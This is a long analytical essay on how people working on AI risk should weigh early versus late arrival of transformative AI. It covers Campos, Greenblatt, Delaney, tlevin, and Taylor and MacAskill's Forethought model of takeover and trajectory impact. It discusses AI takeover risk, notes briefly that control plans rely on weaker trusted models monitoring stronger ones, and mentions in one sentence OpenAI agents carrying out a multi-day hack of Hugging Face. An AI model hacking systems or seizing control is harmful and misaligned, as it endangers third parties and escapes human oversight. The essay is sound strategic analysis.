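Campos called the reader's points good, and he later came much closer to agreeing with them. In October 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) criticised voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a comment on that post, he called the strategy of asking companies kindly "pretty doomed". He reasoned that an honest risk assessment would probably show that a company should stop, so companies would not cooperate with one. He wanted safety advocates to gain bargaining power instead, through policy or the threat of bad publicity. *Thoughts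 on responsible scaling policies and regulation* supported voluntary policies but did not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

By 2025, Campos was running SaferAI, which rates companies on how they manage risk. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that companies had been choosing which risks to cover. One would have a policy on persuasion and another on cyberattacks, and no company was better than the rest on everything. The EU's code gives developers of the most advanced models a common list of risks and helps them comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed. Meta had not, and Campos thought it could eventually be fined 3% or 4% of its global revenue.

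Companies may sign the code without following it, and Campos expected enforcement to be gradual. Even so, the code supports the reader's objection, since companies that had chosen their own risks accepted a common list once a law backed it. In 2022, Campos was unsure whether standards and audits would work better before or after 2030. He thought extra time would help governments close loopholes. But if China were leading by then, the rules might depend on the Brussels effect, in which foreign companies follow EU rules to get access to the EU market. He didn't consider that effect very reliable.

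Corporate governance can still be the better choice for someone who expects AI within a year or two, because a company can change its own policy without waiting for a legislature. For someone who expects it a few years later, the objection weakens Campos's ranking, since the prospect of a law is part of why companies listen.

### The claims about companies and awareness in 2026

AGI has not yet arrived by the demanding definitions, so nobody can yet tell whether Campos was right that an existing organisation will build it. But his reason, that newcomers need too long to catch up, looks weaker than it did. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after Campos wrote. In February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model in the research organisation Epoch AI's dataset estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. More training compute doesn't by itself make a model the best, but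 it is one of the main requirements, and xAI had matched or passed its older rivals on it in less than two years.

Campos had partly allowed for this, noting that startups led by senior researchers from the top companies might reach the frontier in at least one area. He expected most of them to lack the compute and money of OpenAI and DeepMind, but Musk could get both. Campos also ranked young companies too low. His ranking didn't mention Anthropic, founded in 2021, but METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Since Anthropic was already developing advanced models in 2022, its success fits the 85% claim but not Campos's ranking.

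The number of leading companies seems closer to his 15 than to 50. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the world's top developers, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading AI firms in China, so there are at most eleven between them. Neither is meant as a complete count, and smaller companies may be trying too.

Compute is also concentrated among a few developers. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The 15% figure is based on a first guess that each laboratory uses half of its parent company's compute. If these estimates are about right, the five developers together had about 35% to 45% of the total. Someone who wants to influence the most advanced models can therefore still do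 a lot by working with a few companies, as Campos advised for early arrival.

Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company can release many models, so this doesn't mean that 200 companies will be competing. But anyone can run a model whose developer publishes the weights, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of these models were only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A good safety policy at the leading companies might therefore protect people from a dangerous capability for only about half a year, unless the developers of open models adopt similar precautions.

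Campos's advice not to publicise the risk depended on governments knowing little about AI. He thought it was hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, so a public campaign might persuade governments to join the race. In the discussion below his post, he said that very few people at an AI summit two months earlier had heard of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The largest training runs probably cost no more than $200 million at the time, and he thought a country like France could speed up AGI considerably by spending $50 billion. Brundage had mentioned government reports on AI, but their existence doesn't show that ministers had read them.

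Karl von Wendt, a novelist who was about to publish a book on the subject, thought that anyone able to join the race had probably already done so. He hoped that public concern would change how AI researchers saw their own work. Campos answered that researchers in San Francisco care much more about their peers' opinions than the public's, so he would rather address scientists and engineers.

Many governments now know about the risk. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies back the International AI Safety Report, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The EU's code for general-purpose AI requires companies to manage the risk of losing control of their models, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, has described the code's rules as a way to prevent existential risks, as reported in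 Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026).

It is harder to tell how much the public understands. AI has billions of users, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have heard the argument that people could lose control of AI. Campos's advice doesn't depend on public understanding, because he limited it to a time when governments knew little about AGI. Once governments were discussing it, he wrote, talking about the risk of accidents would probably be a good strategy. His argument therefore no longer gives people who expect AGI before 2030 a reason to keep quiet about its dangers.

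## The case for concentrating on early arrival

Campos argued that early and late arrival call for different strategies, but he didn't settle which deserves more effort. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival, even though he agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that the range of possible dates is wide. He gave his reasons in spring 2026, in reply to an essay in which Ord urged people to plan for that range.

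### Greenblatt's argument

Early dates contribute most of the sum V = Σ p × g if they are fairly likely and if work does more good when AI arrives early. Greenblatt claimed that both conditions hold. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years (by about September 2028) and a 50% chance within five (by about March 2031).

These figures were close to his own view before he adjusted it for what other experts think. He usually states his forecasts that way so that forecasters don't defer to one another in a circle. He said that full deference would widen his distribution and move its median later, but would also raise the probability of very early arrival, so he didn't think the adjustment mattered much.

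His estimates have still moved a lot. In April 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) that he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He called these guesses unstable. METR's report on Anthropic came out months later, so neither estimate reflects it.

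Greenblatt had several reasons for thinking g is higher for early dates. The most familiar is neglectedness. If AI arrives late, many more people, including world leaders, will probably have turned to the problem by then, and projects now under way will have had time to produce results.

Early arrival is also easier to plan for. People already know roughly which companies and countries would build powerful AI in 2028, what techniques they would use, and which political leaders would be in office, but for 2040 they have to guess. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, as Campos's 2022 ranking of likely developers did, so the advantage is probably strong for the next two or three years and much weaker by the end of Greenblatt's five years.

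Greenblatt also considers early arrival more dangerous. Good work can prevent more harm if the chance of catastrophe is 40% than if it is 2%, so he thinks most kinds of work are more valuable if AI arrives early. He notes that this conclusion depends on his views about the size of the risk and which work helps most. It would not hold if early arrival were so dangerous that one more person could hardly change the outcome.

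Finally, he expects people to think more clearly about plans for the near future than about distant ones. He gave no evidence for this, and Elmore saw the opposite in people who dropped good projects for quicker and usually worse ones.

Following this advice might waste effort if AI turns out to be decades away. Greenblatt expects little waste, because he thinks work aimed at early arrival is mostly useful later too, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. The advice depends heavily on this claim. The graduate's policy job scored 3.2 in the first example, but would have scored only 1.0 if it had been useless after 2028.

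The objection Greenblatt took most seriously is that much of the effort should go into making a good future better, not just averting catastrophe, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He disagreed with both points but said he was very uncertain. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought dispute the more general claim that work has more leverage if AI arrives early.

### Changing plans later, and where the danger lies

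In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists some of the same reasons and adds that it is easier to switch from a plan for early arrival to a plan for late arrival than the reverse. The graduate could take the policy job in 2027, see by 2029 that AI is progressing slowly, and then begin her China training, finishing at the end of 2033. If she began the training in 2027 and learned in 2028 that automated AI research was months away, she would have some Mandarin but few contacts in American policy.

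Delaney makes an exception for work that needs many consecutive years, such as building a community. Suppose a network of researchers doubles in size every two years. Starting it two years late halves its size at every later date, and extra money at the end may not make up the difference. Switching is also harder in practice than in theory, since after two years in a policy job the graduate will have a salary, colleagues and perhaps a promotion to give up.

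He also observes that someone who thinks the overall risk from AI is low may still think that early arrival is dangerous. In that case, most of the total risk comes from AI arriving unusually early. The figures below are invented and use a 20% chance of early arrival and an 80% chance of late arrival.

| View of the risk | Chance of catastrophe if AI is early | Chance of catastrophe if AI is late | Total risk | Share of the total from early arrival |
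|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 83% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 70% | 74% | 24% |

The optimist should worry mostly about early arrival, although it is unlikely. For the pessimist, three-quarters of the danger comes from later arrival, so Delaney's argument gives her no reason to focus on early arrival. The argument also applies only to people whose main aim is to avert catastrophe.

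Delaney finds the reasons for concentrating on early arrival a bit stronger than the reasons against, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Greenblatt's spring figures, that date is about March 2029. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, which use a much more demanding milestone, it is in the mid-2040s. Two people could follow Delaney's rule and plan for arrival dates about fifteen years apart, so the rule does little to settle the choice between an early and a late plan until they agree on a forecast.

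Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates. He thinks people with identical forecasts should specialise differently, with staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts focusing more on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates. He expects internal policy at AI companies to matter even if AI arrives very soon, American government policy to matter on almost any timeline, and policy work inside China to matter more on medium and long timelines.

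### Weighting dates by decisions and leverage

To act on these arguments, the graduate needs to know how much extra weight to give early dates. tlevin proposed a way to calculate this in *Timelines to what?*, published in 2026 in Multiplier, a newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He had earlier given Elmore a list of ordinary decisions that depend on the date.

He proposes replacing the date when AI reaches some level of capability with the dates when people make the decisions that matter most for its effects. He thinks some have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after the arrival of AI that could cause human extinction, and if people survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use what AI can do. The important decisions are spread over many years, and many come after the milestones forecasters usually ask about.

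Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by March 2031, but in conversation with tlevin he placed only about 40% of the importance of all decisions before 2033. Tlevin then multiplied each period's importance by an estimate of leverage and called the result DIAL, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
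| Share of decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share after weighting | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

For example, the period before 2029 scores 15 × 3 = 45, or 44% of the four products' total of about 103.

Tlevin applied the method to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level job. He assumed that the degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference afterwards. If she simply planned for AI to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would be equally good, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equals seven years without the degree.

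A simple count, which is not tlevin's, shows how the two kinds of weight change the answer. Work before 2029 is possible only without the degree. The years after 2036 are the same either way, so the count excludes them.

| Weights used | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision importance only | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 |
| Decision importance and leverage | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | 1.4 × (24 + 19) = 60 |

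The degree is slightly better if only the importance of decisions counts, but the job is clearly better once leverage counts too. If m is the multiplier for the years before 2029, the job scores 15m + 45 and the degree scores 63, so the job is better whenever m is above 1.2. With tlevin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to match the job.

The choice therefore depends on the multiplier, and tlevin wrote that his multipliers were "quite possibly" totally wrong. He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving. He thought the arguments for larger ratios were about as good as those for smaller ones.

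The 15% for the years before 2029 may also be too high for this purpose, since neither option can affect decisions already made. If 5 of the 15 points belong to decisions made before 2027, the multiplier has to exceed 1.8 for the job to be the better choice. Tlevin also says the multiplier of 3 applies to worlds where AI arrives before 2029, but he uses it for all decisions made before 2029. A legislature could pass an important AI law in 2028 even if transformative AI arrives in 2040. Few people would be working on it then, so neglectedness would still favour helping, but the argument that early arrival is more dangerous would not apply.

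To be worth the delay, five years of China training has to raise the graduate's effectiveness more than a two-year degree does. Suppose the training lasts from 2027 to the end of 2031, its benefits continue after 2036, and the important decisions are spread evenly within each period. Counting only the importance of decisions, the training has to make her about 1.5 times as effective as she would be if she took the policy job instead. With tlevin's multipliers, the threshold is about 2.6 times. Todd's tenfold gain would exceed both thresholds, and a threefold gain would only just exceed the higher one. Like tlevin's example, this calculation ignores what she would learn on the job.

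### How neglected the work still is

Neglectedness is the easiest part of the multiplier to check against data. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a similar 2025 total, with about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. Its author counted 300 and 100, respectively, for 2022.

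Better counting may explain part of the fivefold rise in the second group. According to the same analysis, non-technical work had been growing by about 30% a year, which would slightly more than double it in three years. The totals cover staff at organisations that focus on AI safety. They miss many academics, particularly in China, and include some people whose organisations mostly study other subjects.

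Funding has grown much faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Other funders are expanding too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some money passes through two of the funders and is counted twice. The second-largest figure for 2026, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is an estimate made before the foundation had published a list of its AI resilience grants.

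The growth in staff provides a rough check on tlevin's multiplier. Suppose the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already at work. The middle of 2027–28 is five years before the middle of 2029–36. If the field grows by 30% a year, it will be 3.7 times as large after five years, which would justify a multiplier of 3.7. At 21% a year, the growth rate that the 2025 analysis found for technical staff, the multiplier would be 2.6. Growth of 4% a year would be enough to raise the multiplier above 1.2, above which the job beats the degree.

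On this assumption, tlevin's multiplier of 3 is reasonable. But the number of useful jobs can also grow. If governments pass AI laws and need thousands of people to enforce them, the field of 2035 could be ten times as large and still short of staff. If useful work grows as fast as the field, neglectedness gives no reason to prefer early dates. The right multiplier probably lies in between, so a figure above 1.2 is much easier to defend than one of 3.

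Head counts are also a poor guide to what a junior applicant would add. An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people completing technical AI safety fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, several times the technical staff counted in 2025. Probably a few hundred more were completing governance fellowships. Many of the technical programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, while organisations struggled to find senior people to supervise the newcomers. If the graduate takes a junior post that someone nearly as good would otherwise fill, most of the good she does there would have happened without her. The argument from neglectedness is stronger for an experienced official or research manager who changes fields in 2027, because she is much harder to replace.

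Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It still prefers to give now, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. It is also preparing for a possible wave of new donations, whose size and timing are uncertain. So a donor has a reason to fund an organisation's growth early even if she has no view on when AI will arrive.

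Some fields are also more neglected than others. The Astralis Foundation funds AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and similar work in Europe. Manifund reports that the foundation expected to raise about $100 million in 2026. It had given out just over $30 million in its first 18 months. Newcomers to China-related work may therefore find more money available than they would expect from the small number of specialists, and funders may find it harder to spend that money well.

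All this concerns the size of the field, not how its members divide their effort between early and late dates. If most of them already plan for early arrival, one more person doing the same adds less than the multiplier implies. Tlevin wasn't sure that the field's current allocation was far from the one that follows from his weights. Delaney suggested measuring how much effort goes towards each range of dates, which would help a newcomer more than another count of the whole field.

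### Whether early-focused work keeps its value

Coefficient Giving's grantmaking gives some support to Greenblatt's claim about transfer. It sped up its grants partly because it thinks transformative AI may come within a few years, yet it considers most of its work worth doing even if AI comes much later. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The speed reflects short timelines, but the institute could keep recruiting for decades.

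The same is true of a $68 million grant to Epoch AI over three years. Its data on models and compute help people who expect AI in 2028, and a record that begins in the 2020s would be even more useful to someone studying the trend in 2040. Greenblatt also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators of later incidents can learn from that work, whenever those incidents happen.

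In most of these cases, early work leaves behind an institution, data or a method. Work tied to particular people or systems loses its value sooner. An adviser who spends 2027 getting to know the officials who run AI policy in one American administration may have few contacts in the next. A safety technique that relies on how today's models are trained may be useless if developers train later models differently. Such work could still be worth doing for 2028, but it deserves little credit in the later columns.

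Focusing only on early arrival can also leave valuable slow work undone. If the few dozen people in AI safety in 2017 had worked only on projects expected to produce benefits by 2020, they would have had little reason to recruit and train others. The field has since grown to more than a thousand people. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but some came from work whose main benefits took years to appear. The field's small size in 2017 strengthens Greenblatt's neglectedness argument, and his proposal relies on the people the field has gained since.

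Some preparation for late arrival is more useful than others if AI arrives earlier than expected. Tlevin points out that a master's degree is fairly flexible, since it remains useful in many circumstances if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research written specifically for late arrival is riskier, because more people will probably be working on the problem by then and the researcher must also guess what AI development will look like. Someone preparing for AI to arrive in the 2030s may therefore do better to acquire general skills than to write detailed plans.

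In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to do if transformative AI comes within the next few years. The organisation's other AI teams, each focused on a subject, hedge across different dates. The graduate can't split her career in the same way, so it matters more for her that the policy job would give her experience she could still use in 2035, while half-finished China training would help her little in 2028.

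## The case that later arrival offers more influence

Greenblatt's case for early dates is mostly about averting catastrophe. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought argued that people should also consider how good the future would be if catastrophe were averted. Considering this weakens the case for early dates and may reverse it for some kinds of work. They called their note rough and said they weren't very confident in its methods or conclusions.

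### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In each case they expect a takeoff to follow, a period of rapid progress in which AI improves AI.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it. Most of the gains will come from better software, and they may come so fast that one company or government gets a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all others. Few industries outside software will have made much use of AI, and there will be no binding international agreement on transformative AI. People who work on AI safety will have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well.

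In the 2035 scenario, the US probably still leads, but China might lead instead, especially if it learns to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Newer companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading AI companies. Governments and companies will have had almost a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.

The United States and China are about equally likely to lead in AI by 2045. The people now working on AI safety will have had nearly twenty more years to learn and build up resources. They may still struggle to spend their money well if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

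Taylor and MacAskill expect takeoff to be slower the later it starts. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. It will probably automate the fastest of these first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software and a later one more on expanding chip production. And if improvements are hard to find, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly after it arrives. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI workers that are about as able as people and still under human control.

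### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

The note divides the good that people can do into two kinds. Takeover impact comes from lowering the risk that AI systems take control of the world against human wishes. It equals the reduction in that risk multiplied by the value of a future without such a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the improvement in the future's value multiplied by the probability of avoiding AI takeover.

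A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter edition of the same note, gives the total gain as

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. The subscript 0 means without the work, and x means with it. The footnote uses the subscript b instead of 0. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact.

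For example, suppose some work raises P from 60% to 62% and K from 0.25 to 0.26. Its takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and its trajectory impact is 0.62 × 0.01 = 0.0062.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as roughly the chance that people survive this century multiplied by how well things go if they do. The 2026 note adds that both factors can depend on when AI arrives.

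This is why work can reduce risk most under one timeline but do the most good under another. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1.2 percentage points if AI research is automated in 2027 and by 1 point if it is automated in 2035. Taylor puts the value of the future without takeover at 0.21 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The researcher's work is worth 0.012 × 0.21 ≈ 0.0025 in the first case and 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 in the second, so the smaller reduction does slightly more good.

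### The value of the future at each date

To get values such as 0.21 and 0.27, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities. They assume that a future is worth little unless it comes close to the best one possible, and that any of four failures over the next century would probably rule that out:

- fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources
- some other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation
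- too few people have values that would lead to the right ones after careful reflection
- people reflect badly, or groups with different values fail to make deals that would serve them all

They left a fifth probability, that people reach a near-best future after avoiding all this, at 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it would change. Each figure below assumes that people have avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above.

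| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
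| Product as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's figure for 2045 contains an error. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157, which makes the future worth about 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, compared with the published 1.93. MacAskill's ratio rises from 1.58 to 1.62. The order of the three dates stays the same for both.

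Taylor calculated the first row from estimates of how likely each country is to get a decisive strategic advantage and how likely a tiny group is to take control if it does. For the second estimate, she used 50% for China at every date. For the US she used 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because a slower takeoff and a better-prepared society make a coup harder.

| Taylor's chance of extreme concentration of power | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
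|---|---|---|---|
| Through a Chinese advantage | 10% × 50% = 5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Through an American advantage | 85% × 22% = 19% | 55% × 10% = 6% | 35% × 7% = 2% |
| Total | 24% | 21% | 27% |

(The total for 2045 implies a 73% chance of avoiding this outcome, but the figure in the note is 75%.) MacAskill reasoned in much the same way. He thought that between the earliest and latest dates, the chance of any country getting a decisive advantage would fall from 90% to 60%, and the chance of the US winning the race to AGI from 95% to 50%.

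The second row hardly affects the result. Later arrival leaves more years in which someone could build a biological weapon or start a war before much more advanced AI helps prevent it, but also more time for defences and treaties. Taylor noted that a very fast takeoff might even prevent a war, because one side could win before the other realised it had a reason to fight.

Taylor's probabilities for good-enough values are about three to four times MacAskill's. MacAskill gave some weight to the idea that only people already somewhat sympathetic to utilitarianism (the view that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing) would end up with the right values. Both thought such people were most likely to hold power in the 2035 scenario. Taylor worried that a fast takeoff would lead people to lock in hasty values, and that a Chinese advantage would concentrate power in the 2045 scenario,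 even if more than 20 people shared that power.

The last row is the hardest to estimate, and MacAskill said he felt particularly unsure about it. Both authors thought an open society would probably help good ideas win. But AI might produce ideas so persuasive that a society could protect itself only through state control of information, which would favour a Chinese-led future. MacAskill credited Taylor with this argument. Taylor also adjusted his estimate in favour of early arrival, because a society that has already avoided a coup and other catastrophes during a fast takeoff has passed a harder test and is probably more competent.

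### How easily the order could change

Both estimates depend most on their least certain rows. In Taylor's estimate, the biggest reason the future is worth less in 2045 than in 2035 is the fall from 55% to 40% in the last row, which removes 27% of the value. In MacAskill's, it is the fall from 19.5% to 13.7% in good-enough values, which removes 30%. Taylor and MacAskill agree on the ranking partly for different reasons, and they discussed their estimates with each other, so their agreement adds little confidence.

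Taylor called her numbers in three of the four rows "illegible guesses". Small changes to them would reverse part of her ranking. If she added five percentage points to each of the last two rows for 2027 and subtracted five from each for 2035, the products would be 0.25 for 2027 and 0.23 for 2035, which would rank 2027 higher.

Taylor and MacAskill first expected the future to be most valuable if AI arrived late, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds after making their estimate, mainly because they had underestimated how much more likely a Chinese advantage becomes with time. They added that they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on another day. They thought the main lesson, whatever the exact figures, was that K matters as well as P.

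### Whether Chinese leadership would make the future worse

According to the note, late arrival loses value mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence. This view combines a forecast that China is more likely to lead if AI arrives later with a judgement that its leadership would be worse than America's.

The note gives two reasons to expect the US to lose its lead, though one reader found the forecast almost unexplained. American control of the chip supply chain may not last, and a later takeoff would depend more on chip production, which China may be able to expand faster. Whether the US will lose its lead is a separate question from how far China trails today, which measurements can help answer.

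The judgement about values is harder to check, but a rough calculation from Taylor's figures shows how much depends on it. If a Chinese advantage carried only the same risk of extreme concentration of power as an American one in the same year, the first row would become 79%, 92% and 94%, and the products would be about 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20. The 2035 scenario would still score well above 2045, partly because Taylor's guesses in the last two rows also take China into account. If those guesses were the same for 2045 as for 2035, the product for 2045 would rise to 0.32 and the two dates would score about the same. Someone who rejects the assumption about China therefore has more reason to favour late arrival than someone who accepts it.

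Delaney, writing as OscarD (2025), made a case for the assumption in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He set aside some of the usual objections to the party because he thought a government that no one could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, and very capable AI might make central planning work tolerably well. He tentatively expected most people in such a future to live fairly good lives, though he admitted that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when they were secure.

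His main worry was that such a future would miss most of the value it could have had. He thought the best futures would require a lot of moral progress, and that societies with many competing views are better at it than societies run by one leader or a few. He pointed to Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, as a sign that the problem lies in the system of government. He also expected a Chinese lead to raise the risk of takeover. He thought fewer people in China understand that risk, and that because the US is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow and leave both countries racing. The formula counts takeover risk under P, so this effect would be in addition to Taylor and MacAskill's estimate of K.

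Leopold Aschenbrenner put the case more strongly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a post critical of such views, quotes Amodei's argument that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse to be cruel. AI would remove that limit. But AI would also remove it for an American who seized power, which is why Taylor gives coups in the US a 22% chance if an American advantage comes as early as 2027.

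*China won't win the AI race* also asks whether the world would become less authoritarian if a different country dominated it. Wei Dai, replying to OscarD, doubted that Western government would survive AGI, wherever the transition began. He feared that groups in the West might break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules. He also observed that many more people in the West believe some people deserve eternal punishment, and that one of these believers might use AI to inflict it. He was torn, and said he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite his family's history with it. He considered both futures very risky if AI arrives soon.

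Survey data count somewhat against his point about punishment. David Althaus reported that in a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that many Chinese participants had answered carelessly. One of the researchers replied that the overall share of people with such views hardly changed when they removed all the attention checks. Even if the figures are right, a survey of the public is weak evidence about the few people who would hold power if either country's leaders took over the state.

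Another commenter, Joseph Chu, disputed Delaney's expectations about safety and equality. He cited an interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described meeting a member of China's Politburo who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously. Hinton thought China was more likely than the US to act on that risk. Chu also argued that a nominally communist party might share the wealth from AI more evenly than a few company owners would, although the party might just as easily keep it for itself.

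None of this supports a precise number. Taylor's 50% for China could be too high if she underestimates its leaders' willingness to share power, or too low if Delaney is right that one person or a few already hold most of the power. Delaney judged futures mainly by wellbeing, and he acknowledged that the case for preferring American leadership is stronger for people who value democracy and individual rights for their own sake.

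### Who should plan for which date

On Taylor and MacAskill's ratios, planning for 2027 is better than planning for 2035 for people trying to prevent takeover only if it lets them lower the risk by at least 1.29 times as much (Taylor's figures) or 1.54 times as much (MacAskill's). Taylor and MacAskill thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well meet this threshold. Such people would meet it easily if tlevin's multiplier of 3 for early work is about right and describes risk reduction. A multiplier of 1.2, which was enough to favour a job over a degree in his example, would be too low.

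These ratios measure only leverage, so a planner still has to weight them by the probability of each date. METR's report on Anthropic led many people to assign a higher probability to early arrival. But the end of 2027 was almost two years away in January 2026 and is one year away at the end of 2026, so fewer people can start soon enough to make a difference.

Funders have more reason to plan for arrival near 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and by 2035 more organisations could exist to use the money. A slow takeoff might also let a funder pay for as many AI systems to do research as it could afford, without having to find and train each one.

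Money can also grow in the meantime. According to the note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. But waiting can also leave a funder with much less to give. Of the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021, $16.5 billion came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the following year. And by 2035, governments and other donors may have taken the best opportunities.

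Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommended that people trying to improve the future focus on long timelines, such as AI arriving in 2045. They thought people would be more likely to avoid AI takeover if AI arrived late, because there would be more safety research and a slower takeoff. A slower takeoff helps because most plans for controlling a powerful model use weaker, trusted models to watch and test it, which works less well when capabilities jump. However, today's models pick up human values fairly well because they learn from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not.

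The note doesn't mention that this reason for waiting is limited, because the probability of avoiding takeover can't exceed 100%. If that probability is 80% for early arrival, later arrival can make an improvement at most 1.25 times as valuable. Taylor and MacAskill also expect people in AI safety to lose influence over AI projects as governments take control or China moves ahead. If that loss cut the improvement they could make by a quarter, early work would be better.

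The limit is much looser for pessimists. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 10% when AI arrives early and 30% when it arrives late, the same improvement is worth three times as much in the late case. Delaney gives pessimists a similar reason to plan for long timelines, which is that the futures in which people survive would mostly be those where AI came late. He also lists career capital as a reason, because many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years.

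### The four kinds of work

Taylor and MacAskill don't rank governance, China-related work, hardware and information security against each other, so most of what follows is inference from their argument.

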